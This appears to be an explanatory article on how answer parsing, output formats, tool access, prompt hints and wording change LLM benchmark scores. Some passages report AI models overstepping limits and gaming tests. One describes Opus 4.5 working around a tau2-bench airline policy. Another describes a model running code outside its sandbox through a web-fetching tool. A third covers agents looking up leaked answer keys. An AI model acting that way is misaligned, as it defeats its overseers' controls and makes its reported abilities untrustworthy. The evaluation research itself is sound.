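B gets four points more of the tasks right than A but scores 1.4 points lower. If A's extraction rate stays at 99%, B loses its lead as soon as its own rate falls below 93.8%. In general, the order reverses when *e*(A)/*e*(B) is greater than *c*(B)/*c*(A), which is 76/72, or about 1.06, in this example. When the models are closer, a smaller difference in extraction rates reverses the order. If A were right on 75% of the tasks, about 1.3 points would be enough. Losing answers at the same rate distorts the comparison much less. With A at 72% again and both extraction rates at 92%, B would lead by 3.7 points instead of four.

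Finding *c* or *e* requires reading the responses that the program failed to parse. However, an evaluator can also split the same score into the share of responses that yield any answer and the accuracy among those. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) did this for a small Llama model trained on two logic exercises, translating sentences into symbols and constructing counterexamples. On a third exercise, choosing which conclusions follow from a set of premises, the model's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3% after the training, which looks as though the training had made the model worse at logic.

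Before the training, 97.3% of the responses settled on an answer, and 37.7% of those answers were right. Afterwards, only 61.0% settled on one, and 35.0% of those were right. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from responses that never settled on an answer. The model had carried over the format of its training exercises and often wrote long derivations without reaching an answer. The extractor hadn't necessarily lost correct answers in these responses. Someone has to read them to tell whether the extractor missed an answer or the model never gave one.

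*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, shows how much credit strong models can lose to a strict parser. The scorer compares answers by position, so one missing line can push every later answer out of place. Removing item labels and splitting up answers written on one line raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Runs that were already cleanly formatted did not gain from this clean-up, so the strict parser had distorted the gaps between models as well as their scores.

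An evaluator also can't assume that an extraction rate measured on one test will hold on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the share of responses that a regular expression failed to parse for a range of open-weight models. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, the share was 0.1% on school science questions and 21.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For Gemma-3 27B, it rose only from 0.0% to 3.6%. Larger models didn't always have lower failure rates, as the share on GPQA was only 4.9% for the eight-billion-parameter version of Apertus. These rates cover both right and wrong responses, so they can't be used directly as 1 − *e* in the formula. Still, the gap of more than 17 points between the larger Apertus model and Gemma-3 on GPQA could easily hide the difference an evaluator wants to measure.

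### Credit for an answer the model never gave

A looser parser loses fewer correct answers, but it can also extract an answer from a response that gives none. When MMLU-Pro's other patterns fail, its parser takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. The word "I" is in that range, so the parser reads a response that ends "I cannot decide" as option I. The multiple-choice extractor that Berriche and colleagues published for comparison has a similar weakness. One of its fallback rules accepts a line that starts with a letter from A to D, unless a closing parenthesis follows. As written, that rule would read "Because the server is exposed" as option B.

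SecEval, another of the eight benchmarks in the audit, allows five tokens (word fragments) for an answer, but the interface to GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as if they were responses, searched them for the letters A to D, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When Berriche and colleagues raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

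The formula needs a second term for this kind of error:

measured accuracy = *c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

The new quantity *f* is the share of responses without a correct answer that the parser marks as correct anyway. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly, and rambles without choosing on the other 20%. If the parser picks up a random letter from each rambling response, a quarter of them will be marked correct, and the model will score 65% instead of 60%. Responses that plainly state that the model doesn't know the answer don't raise the score this way, provided they contain no stray letter.

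Stray matches may be correct more often than random guesses, because a model often mentions the right option while reasoning. In one response from the audit, Llama-3.3 first named the correct category of software weakness, then contradicted itself, proposed other categories, and looped without settling on one. A parser that takes the first match would have marked this response correct.

Loose fallback rules can also hide a parser's failures. Powers and colleagues record wrong answers separately from extraction failures. Phi3, a small Microsoft model, scored 10.4% on advanced probability and statistics but only 2.5% on eighth-grade mathematics. Few of its responses counted as extraction failures, so Powers and colleagues concluded that it had simply given wrong answers, though they noted that the prompt format might have had an effect. But their fallback rules accept numerical values and symbolic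 expressions, so the parser will rarely report a failure. It can instead pick up the wrong number and record a wrong answer. Someone would have to read a sample of the responses to rule out this kind of error.

### Four ways to collect an answer

| Design | How it can lose a correct answer | How it can give false credit |
|---|---|---|
| Text marker, such as "FINAL ANSWER:" | The model rewords the marker or runs out of tokens before reaching it | The marker also appears in the reasoning |
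| XML element or boxed expression | The model leaves out half of the tag or puts extra text inside | The response has several boxes and the parser picks the wrong one |
| JSON or a submit tool | The syntax is invalid, or the model answers in prose and never submits | The harness accepts an early guess as the final answer |
| Free text read by a second model | The second model overlooks or misreads the answer | The second model treats a possibility as a decision |

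**A text marker** is easy to explain and to search for, but the model has to write it before generation stops. Powers and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of Qwen3 4B because early trials showed that thinking could use up much of the token limit before the marker appeared. In a related fault, RedSage-Bench's settings stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while reasoning, before giving any answer, and scored 0.0%. Without that stopping rule, and with enough room to finish its reasoning, it scored 85.9%.

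**An XML element or a boxed expression** marks the start and end of the answer, so the parser can reject anything unexpected inside. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn the model received one or more of the words and had to report the running total between a pair of answer tags, with no text outside them. A response counted as a format failure if it had no tags or had anything other than a whole number inside them.

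Sinha and colleagues describe the rate of such failures as low, at "around 0.1". This is a fraction, since the same measure reaches 1.0 for a model that ran out of room for its text, so it means about 10% of samples rather than 0.1%. That rate would matter a great deal in a comparison of models a few points apart, but it matters little next to the main result, in which even the best model's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Qwen3-8B had a higher rate because the prompt left it nowhere to do its sums except inside the tags, so it wrote "39 + 51 = 90" where the parser expected "90".

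Boxed expressions come from mathematical typesetting, and models see many of them in training. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026) tested in *FIREBENCH* whether models could follow a slightly different format. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct complied every time when the prompt asked for the usual `\boxed{}`. When it asked for square brackets, `\boxed[]`, GPT-4.1 complied 53% of the time and Qwen3 73%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models memorise particular formats in training instead of learning to follow format instructions. An unusual tag can therefore create a 20-point gap in compliance between two models that always comply with the usual one.

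With **JSON**, a standard way of writing data as named fields, the program doesn't have to search through prose for the answer. A submit tool works similarly, because the model passes its answer to a function. But a model may still write a correct answer in its final message and fail to call the tool, which the reminder in InterCode's new agent is meant to prevent. JSON may also affect the model's reasoning more than simpler tags do, because the model has to produce the required structure along with its solution.

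A second model can extract an answer written in almost any form. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for all 486,620 grading calls in their standardised runs (ten models, 48,662 questions each). They instructed it to extract the answer stated in the response, ignore options that appeared only in the reasoning, and not correct or improve anything. It then compared the extracted answer with the reference.

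Human reviewers agreed with this judge on all 80 decisions in a random sample. Because a random sample contains few hard cases, a second check covered 120 decisions in which the judge had found no answer or had disagreed with a regular expression. It was right on 113 of these (94.2%), and its errors went in both directions. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ten models tested, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded every model's responses except its own, on all but one task. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own grading than under Sonnet's.

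The regular expression did worse, disagreeing with GPT-5.4 on 50,456 multiple-choice responses, about one in eight. Sonnet agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.1% of these responses that it regraded. This is good evidence for using a model as the judge, at least on questions with short answers and a reference answer.

Other checks give slightly less reassuring figures. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract answers, and human annotators found it 95–99% accurate, depending on the task. Its accuracy was slightly lower on responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash than on those from other models. If an extraction model makes more errors on one model's responses than on another's, it distorts the comparison between them, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

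Rabern and colleagues estimate that their extractor, GPT-4o, was 98–99% accurate on 100 responses. But GPT-4o also did the first round of checking, and flagged five of its own extractions as doubtful. A human reviewed those five and ten others, and found one clear error, where the model under test had changed its answer partway through and the extractor had missed the change. No human reviewed the other 85, so the estimate relies largely on GPT-4o's check of its own extractions.

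When a second model does the grading, a parser also has to extract its verdict. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) tests a system that asks a language model to rate search results from 0 to 3 and to write "##final score:" before the number. The paper's code tries this pattern, then two weaker ones, and returns 0 if all of them fail. About 1.7% of the outputs from LLaMA-3-8B were invalid. Because 0 also means "irrelevant", the code records a verdict it can't read as a rating of "irrelevant", and the final table doesn't separate these failures from real 0 ratings.

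Some evaluators combine the designs. For short factual questions, *Probing Memes in LLMs* extracts whatever follows "Answer:" and then uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether that text matches the reference. This tolerates differences in wording but still loses any response without the marker, because GPT-4.1 receives only the extracted text.

### Does a strict format make models reason worse?

In the cases so far, the model reached the right answer but the program failed to find it. A strict format might also prevent the model from reaching the right answer, which no parser can repair. Evaluators who have saved the responses can mark them again under a different rule, but to measure an effect on reasoning, they have to run the model again with a different format.

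The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which found that strict formats reduced performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%, according to the summary in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). Part of this drop may come from the order of the fields rather than from JSON itself. A language model writes from left to right, so if a JSON template puts the answer before the reasoning, the model must answer before it has worked through the problem, and the reasoning that follows can't change the answer. An evaluator can easily change the order so that the reasoning comes first.

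Later experiments narrowed the claim. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models in four output formats on mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. It measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next token that would break the required structure. Most combinations of open-weight model, task and format lost accuracy with or without constrained decoding, so the request alone was enough to do harm. Letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Recent closed models from commercial providers lost almost no accuracy.

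*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes the idea that closed models are immune to format effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but the smaller Claude Haiku, also closed, lost 36 points on the same task. The paper argues that following a format uses some of a model's capacity, which hurts only when the task leaves little to spare. An analysis of 81 failures fits this account, since weaker models tended to leave out reasoning while stronger ones made arithmetic errors.

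If that is right, even the best models should lose accuracy on hard enough problems. Claude Opus 4.7's score did fall from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is thin evidence, because AIME has 30 problems a year and the drop amounts to fewer than two of them. The effect on Haiku is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

In a comparison between models, how much the effect differs between them matters more than its average size. Requiring JSON would add about 36 points to Sonnet's lead over Haiku on that task, although both models received the same instructions. Using the same prompt for every model can't cancel this kind of model-prompt interaction.

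Agents have a further problem because earlier answers stay in the text that the model reads. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to think step by step before each answer, the models stopped doing so after a few turns. They had begun to imitate the earlier turns in the record, which contained only answers. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the record solved this but made the input much longer.

Contestants in *The IOL-AI Challenge* instead gave up step-by-step reasoning to protect the answer format. Thirty-three teams tried it, but it lowered scores on average, and none of the top six kept it. The written reasoning made answers harder to extract and used up limited running time, so the contest can't show which problem lowered scores more.

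### When is the format part of the test?

It is sometimes fair to penalize a model for a format failure. Zhang and colleagues built FireBench for companies that feed a model's output into other software. If an invoice system requires a particular set of fields and receives a paragraph of prose, it breaks, even if every figure in the paragraph is right. For such companies, format compliance is worth measuring, and the extractor should be as strict as their software.

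Most benchmarks don't claim to measure format compliance. Berriche and colleagues checked all eight of theirs and found that none does, so they accept any clear statement of the right answer. This seems the right default for a test of knowledge or reasoning. If a model knows which flaw an attacker used but writes "B, because..." when the parser accepts only "B", a score of zero doesn't reflect its knowledge of cybersecurity.

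Sinha and colleagues had a better reason to be strict. They count format failures as a limitation of the model, and their experiment also needed a strict rule because it tested how long a model could keep a running total without writing out its working. A lenient parser that took 90 from "39 + 51 = 90" would have given credit for the working that the experiment ruled out. Format failures became negligible when thinking was switched on and the models could do the arithmetic there.

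When a benchmark does count following a format as a skill, that skill should be scored separately, because models that do better on other tasks don't always follow formats better. Eleven models scored between 39.9% and 86.9% on FireBench's format tasks. GPT-4.1 came first, well ahead of the newer GPT-5.1, but scored only 32.5% on sorting the rows of a table. Zhang and colleagues also compared reasoning and plain versions of three models, and each reasoning version did better overall but worse on format. The format score fell by about one point for GPT-5.1, two for Kimi K2 and 26 for Qwen3 235B. A reasoning test that used enough unfamiliar formats and combined both abilities in a single score could therefore rank the plain Qwen3 above its reasoning version.

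## What changes when tools are allowed, forbidden or encouraged?

An evaluator also chooses which tools the harness provides. The prompt may permit or forbid these tools, and it may push the model to use them more or less often. Reports often reduce these three choices to "with tools" or "without tools".

Allowing tools can roughly double a model's score. Chartography is a set of 100 questions about specialised charts, such as wind roses and survival curves. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model scores 42.6% on it from the image alone and 86.2% when it can also crop the image and run code.

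| Tool in the harness | Wording in the prompt | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | The model can do the task without the tool |
| Present | Forbids it | The same, provided the model obeyed |
| Present | None | The model can do the task, and decides for itself when the tool is worth using |
| Present | Urges it | The model can do the task when pushed to use the tool |
| Present | Requires it | The model can do the task by the evaluator's chosen method |

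A report could describe either of the first two rows as "without tools" and any of the last three as "with tools".

### Removing a tool and forbidding it

An evaluator who wants to know how well a model calculates unaided can take the Python tool out of the harness, or leave it there and add "Do not use Python" to the prompt. Removing the tool leaves the model no way to run Python and also removes the tool's description from its input. Adding the instruction tests both calculation and instruction following. A model that uses Python anyway can get the right answer and outscore a model that follows the instruction, unless somebody checks the transcripts.

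Models differ in how well they obey instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, but with fewer safeguards) was less likely to ignore explicit constraints than its predecessors. If a prompt's ban on a tool stops the newer model but doesn't always stop the older one, the comparison favours the older model because it sometimes uses the forbidden tool.

A written ban also needs careful wording. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case from τ2-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy reservations, but the agent still has functions for cancelling, booking and changing cabin class. Opus 4.5 sometimes cancelled a reservation and booked a new one, or upgraded the passenger to a cabin that permits changes and then changed the flight. The benchmark's correct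 answer was a refusal, so the model lost points. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped doing this.

Removing the functions would not have worked here, because the agent needs them for other customers. When permission depends on circumstances, the evaluator has to state the limits in the instructions, and following them is part of the agent's task. But this is not a reason to leave a forbidden tool available in a test of mathematics or chart reading.

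Removing a tool can also fail to remove an ability if the remaining tools provide it. For example, a model without a search tool can still reach the internet if its command line has a connection. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a tool for fetching web pages gave a model more power than intended because it accepted any address the model wrote. The model could send its own JavaScript through a public web service, which would run the code outside the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agent) and make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic switched to a tool that opens only addresses already in the conversation, such as search results and links on pages the model has fetched.

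A list of tool names does not fully describe a tool condition, because the score can also depend on how a ban is enforced. In ProgramBench, for example, the agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, without the internet or decompilers, which turn compiled programs back into readable code. Anthropic's description gives this rule but not how it is enforced. If the sandbox blocks the internet and contains no decompiler, the score measures only how well the model rebuilds programs. If only the prompt forbids them, the score also depends on whether the model complied.

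### Scores with and without tools

The clearest evidence on tools comes from running the same model with and without them, keeping everything else fixed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, some with images, designed to be hard even for specialists and hard to answer with a quick web search. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on HLE once with no tools and once with web search, page fetching, code execution and the ability to call tools from code. Both runs used the same reasoning setting and a limit of one million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

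| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | +4.1 |
| HLE | Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | +6.0 |
| HLE | Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | +7.0 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | +47.6 |
| Chartography | Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | +53.4 |
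| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | +0.406 |
| BenchCAD | Claude Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | +0.299 |
| BenchCAD | Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | +0.455 |

With tools, Fable 5.1 had a net gain of about 100 correct answers on HLE. Tools may have corrected 150 answers and spoiled 50, for instance when the model trusted a bad web page, but the two overall scores can't show how many answers changed in each direction.

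The tools also reduced Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5, from 4.3 points to 1.4 on HLE and from 13 points to 3.2 on Chartography. As with the prompt wording discussed earlier, the effect of tools depends on the model. The evidence is stronger for Chartography because all the Claude models ran at maximum effort both with and without tools. For HLE, Anthropic refers readers to an earlier system card for the older models' settings, and any difference in settings could account for some of the change.

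Tools changed the order of models on BenchCAD, a test in which the model sees an industrial part from several angles and writes code that reproduces it. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the reproduced shape overlaps with the real one. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were practically tied without tools, but Opus 5 led by 0.146 when they could crop images and run code. Someone choosing between them for design work would learn almost nothing from the scores without tools.

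How much more tools help one model than another depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as the share of errors removed. On Chartography, tools raised Opus 5's score by about ten points more than Fable 5.1's, but Opus 5 also had more errors to correct. Its error rate fell from 70.4% to 17.0%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57.4% to 13.8%, so tools removed 76% of each model's errors. On HLE, however, they removed 16% of Opus 5's errors and only 10% of Fable 5.1's.

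Comparing scores from different tool conditions can also exaggerate progress. When both models used tools, Fable 5.1 scored 1.2 points higher than Fable 5 on HLE. The difference between Fable 5.1's score with tools and Fable 5's score without them is 7.2 points.

The same mistake is easy to make when comparing models from different companies. Anthropic's summary table in the Fable 5.1 card has no HLE score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and no column for a Google model, so its HLE scores only allow comparisons among Claude models. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems from June 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 65.99%, both without tools. Mythos 5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 points when neither uses tools, but by more than seven if its score with tools is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's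 score without them.

Allowing tools may also come with a larger token budget. A summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The run with tools could use up to three million tokens, because the harness compacted the conversation every 50,000 tokens. Some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from this larger budget. Fable 5.1 had the same one-million-token limit in both conditions and no compaction, so its smaller gain is easier to interpret.

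On *AIME 2025*, the American mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% without tools and 100% with Python, a gap of about two of the 30 problems. Anthropic describes one set of reasoning settings for the test, so Python seems to be the only difference. Because 100% is the maximum, these scores don't show how much more Python could have helped on harder problems.

Anthropic also suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. Rephrased AIME questions and official solutions had remained in the training data despite efforts to filter them out. On one problem, about the divisors of 2025, Opus 4.5's working ended in a fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. A memorised answer earns the point with or without Python, so such questions raise both scores and make it harder to see how much the tool would have helped.

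### Two changes at once

Some published pairs of runs differ in both tools and reasoning. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on HLE once with reasoning but no tools, and once with web search, page fetching and code execution but no reasoning. On FigQA, which asks questions about figures from biology papers, Opus 4.5 scored 54.9% without tools or reasoning, and 69.2% with an image-cropping tool and a reasoning budget of 32,768 tokens.

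Two factors, each on or off, make four possible runs. The two benchmarks fill opposite corners:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **No tools** | FigQA: 54.9% | HLE, first run |
| **Tools** | HLE, second run | FigQA: 69.2% |

To see what is missing, write s(T, R) for the score, where T is 1 if the model has tools and R is 1 if reasoning is on. Three quantities then describe the results:

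tool effect = s(1, 0) − s(0, 0)

reasoning effect = s(0, 1) − s(0, 0)

interaction = s(1, 1) − s(1, 0) − s(0, 1) + s(0, 0)

The interaction is positive if tools and reasoning together help more than the sum of their separate effects. FigQA's rise of 14.3 points is the sum of the tool effect, the reasoning effect and the interaction. The HLE pair gives s(1, 0) − s(0, 1), which is the tool effect minus the reasoning effect. If that difference is positive, tools alone did better than reasoning alone, but we can't recover either effect from it. We also can't estimate the interaction from the pair, because no HLE run had both tools and reasoning.

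Three made-up sets of results, all consistent with the FigQA scores after rounding, show how different the explanations could be:

| What helped | Neither | Tool only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 55% | 69% | 55% | 69% |
| Reasoning | 55% | 55% | 69% | 69% |
| Only the combination | 55% | 55% | 55% | 69% |

In the last row, the model has to reason about where to crop, so neither change helps on its own. Running the two missing conditions would distinguish these cases.

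The gap matters because Anthropic drew a conclusion about tools from these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 11.4 points on FigQA (from 52.3% to 63.7%), while Opus 4.5 gained 14.3 and the older Opus 4.1 gained less than Sonnet. Anthropic took this to mean that stronger models are better at "further reasoning and analysis with tools". That may be right, but Opus 4.5's extra 2.9 points could also have come from reasoning alone. Separating these explanations for two models would take eight runs, four per model. In the 2026 results, the strongest of the three models on HLE and Chartography gained the fewest points, which also counts against a general rule that stronger models gain more.

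The missing FigQA runs can't be estimated from other benchmarks either. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 on three versions of SWE-bench with and without a 64,000-token reasoning budget, and tools were available in every run. The model scored 80.6% with reasoning and 80.9% without it on Verified, 51.6% and 52.0% on Pro, and 76.2% both times on Multilingual. Extended reasoning didn't raise the score on any version when the model could already read files and run code, but it might still help when the model has to crop a biology figure.

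Even "reasoning off" can be misleading in an agent run. On CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic turned off Opus 4.5's built-in thinking but gave it a "think" tool, which let it reason between steps. An agent can also reason in ordinary text between tool calls. Evaluators should therefore report which form of reasoning they disabled.

Two runs, one with tools and one without, are enough to show what tools add to a model that is already reasoning hard. Chartography and BenchCAD took this approach, holding reasoning at maximum effort and changing only the tools. Their results don't show which tool made the difference, because the cropping tool and the container for running code were added together. Two more runs, each with only one of the tools, would show which one did.

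### Telling a model to use its tools

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model had two tools, a command line and an editor that replaces strings. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that it had used a "minor prompt addition", which began, "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times." The addition also told the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

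There is good reason to expect such a hint to help, because a programming agent can stop after its first plausible fix, having read only part of the code. An agent that keeps calling tools will probably read more files and run the program more often, and writing a test first forces it to identify the fault. But a model could also reach 100 tool calls through repeated searches that lengthen the run and fill its context without improving the fix.

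Anthropic's announcement gives no score without the addition, so the addition's effect on the 77.2% is unknown. The addition also combines two instructions, to make many tool calls and to write tests first, so readers can't tell which one mattered. Separating their effects would take another four-cell design: neither instruction, each one alone, and both.

Ten more trials without the hint, the same number Anthropic averaged to get 77.2%, would probably reveal an effect of two points or more. If the trials are independent, chance variation between runs gives an average over 5,000 attempts a standard error of at most 0.6 points, so the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of at most about 0.85 points. An evaluator should also record the number of tool calls, because a hint that leaves this number unchanged has not worked as a tool hint, even if the score changes.

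Comparing models requires knowing how the hint affects each of them. Suppose model A tends to stop early and the hint raises its score from 70% to 75%, while model B already tests its work thoroughly and stays at 74%. B leads by four points without the hint and trails by one with it. Giving the hint only to A produces the same result as giving it to both, because it doesn't change B's score, but a reader can't know this without a run of B with the hint. Anthropic took OpenAI's scores in the Sonnet 4.5 announcement from OpenAI's own publications, so there was no such run. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's additions to the τ2-bench prompts.

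The same hint may also help on one benchmark and hurt on another. FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, counts a correct change as a failure if it touches files outside the task's scope. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's score peaked at medium effort, because at higher settings the model added small unrequested changes, such as an edit to a documentation page. A prompt that asked for as much tool use as possible could easily lead to more of these changes.

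On FrontierCode, Anthropic tried an instruction asking for brevity and no unnecessary comments or documentation. It reduced the out-of-scope edits, but Anthropic reported the scores without it to keep to the official evaluation. On the main version of the benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% at its best effort setting, behind Fable 5's 53.5%. Reporting scores this way is more useful for comparisons, since the published score comes from the standard prompt and readers still learn that some of the lost points depend on an instruction. Anthropic could have shown how many points by also publishing the score with the brevity instruction.

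A tool's description can also contain hints, which a reader who compares only system prompts will miss. "Searches the web" and "Searches the web; use this before answering any factual question" describe the same function, but the second encourages more searching. To test the effect, an evaluator should change only the description and keep the function, its inputs and its outputs the same. If the new version also returned longer results, any difference in behaviour could come from either change.

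Tool design can favour a model in a similar way. On BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, Anthropic added a tool that retrieves whole documents instead of short extracts, partly because Claude had trained with full documents in web search. The scores changed, and the test became closer to how customers use Claude, but a model trained on extracts might gain less from the new tool.

### When the answer is on the web

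Web access, unlike a calculator, can let an agent score points without doing the task. The questions and answers of a public benchmark are often online, in the dataset itself, in papers that discuss it, or in forum posts, so an agent that searches for the text of a question may find the answer key.

A model can use the web without cheating. In GAIA, GPT-4 found the entomologist's specimens by reading a page about them, which is what the question asked it to do. Web use becomes a problem when the source is about the benchmark rather than the subject. For HLE, Anthropic excludes "HLE-specific sources", so a model may read a chemistry paper but not a page that discusses the exam's questions.

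A *blocklist* stops the search and fetch tools from opening known sources of answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, included one for HLE as an appendix. The list in the Fable 5.1 card, from September, has 73 entries. Some are obvious, such as the exam's own site and Hugging Face, which hosts benchmark datasets. Eight more appear to be shortcuts to Hugging Face or mirrors of it. Other entries block web archives, translation services and page-reading services, which can display a blocked page under a different address, and code search engines, which can find copies of the questions in public software projects.

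The list also includes two posts on X, a Medium article and a page on the shopping site AliExpress. Nobody could have predicted that answers would appear in all these places, so a blocklist will always lag behind the leaks. Blocking the whole of Hugging Face or Course Hero, a site for study notes, also removes pages that might legitimately help. Two evaluators who both give a model "web search" but use different blocklists are testing it under different tool conditions.

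*Transcript review* is used to find leaks that a blocklist missed. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic flagged a correct answer for review if the model had visited a known answer site, if the transcript contained the words "last exam", or if Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the answer as taken from the web. People then read every flagged transcript and marked the confirmed cases wrong. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was reviewing every transcript, and confirmed cases were still marked wrong.

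Marking leaked answers wrong removes unearned points, but it can also remove points the model would have earned without the leaks. Suppose a model finds leaked answers to 100 of HLE's 2,500 questions and could have solved 50 of them without the leaks. Marking all 100 wrong lowers its score by two percentage points that it would have earned, which is half of Fable 5.1's gain from tools. Running those questions again with the leaking page blocked would give a fairer score.

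Better checks for leaks can also make a new model look worse. Anthropic considerably improved its methods for Opus 4.5 and warned that this might affect the comparison with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, whose transcripts had gone through weaker checks. It also said it couldn't speak for other developers' methods. Since stricter checks only take points away, the developer that looks hardest for leaks is at a disadvantage in a table that combines several companies' results.

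The simplest response is an *explicit rule* in the prompt, telling the model to research the subject but not to look for the benchmark or its answers. A reviewer can then count a search for either as a violation without guessing whether the model recognized that it was forbidden. But the rule is only an instruction, so it has the weaknesses described above, and it also reveals that an answer key exists. It works best alongside a blocklist and a review of the transcripts, and its wording should be the same for every model.

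NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. It urges evaluators to adopt AI tools for analysing transcripts, look for cheating and share what they find. Sharing is especially useful here because once one evaluator reports a page that leaks answers, the others can block it too.

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with about 100,000 web documents that people have checked, so every model searches the same material and pages published later can't leak answers. The choice of tools still affects scores. In single runs, giving models a memory tool raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 67.59% to 72.89%, Sonnet 4.5 from 60.36% to 67.23% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 from 52.53% to 54.70%. Sonnet gained about three times as many points as Haiku.

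## How far do small changes in wording and layout move scores?

Researchers have reported large changes in scores from prompt edits as small as a synonym or an extra line break, even though such edits, unlike a new tool, don't give a model another way of doing a task. The best-known figure comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied features such as capital letters, spacing and item labels in prompts for multiple-choice and classification tasks. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these layout changes alone moved scores by up to 76 percentage points.

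That figure is the worst case, and it comes from models that are now old. In another early experiment from the same summary, Lu and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the worked examples in a prompt, and accuracy varied widely. This result matters more for comparisons because the best order for one model often did not suit another.

### One character between worked examples

Su and colleagues made an even smaller change, varying only the separator between the solved examples in a prompt. Many question-and-answer benchmarks show the model a few of these examples before the real question. The researchers tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, and tested them mainly on MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on subjects from history to mathematics.

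| Model | Gap between best and worst separator on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 points |

By choosing the separator, an evaluator could put any of the three open models in first place.

GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with a question mark, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. These were the best and worst results from 30 prompts, so the gap between them doesn't show how much scores typically varied. Across all the separators, GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 8.8 points. The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be just under six points, which is still more than the two to four points that papers often present as progress.

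Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points, so some of the loss probably arose because the model misidentified where one example ended and the next began. GAIA can't have this problem because its prompt contains no worked examples, but a harness such as smolagents might, since its prompt contains four.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. A language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, *h*, and transforms that list in a series of layers. Let Δh be the difference between the lists for two prompts, and *P* the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Then, approximately:

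|Δ log P| ≤ ‖∇ log P‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor on the right is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the numbers, and the second is how far apart the two prompts are. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompts with the same meaning moved apart across the layers, from a distance near 0 to about 70, whereas an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly pulled pictures of the same kind closer together.

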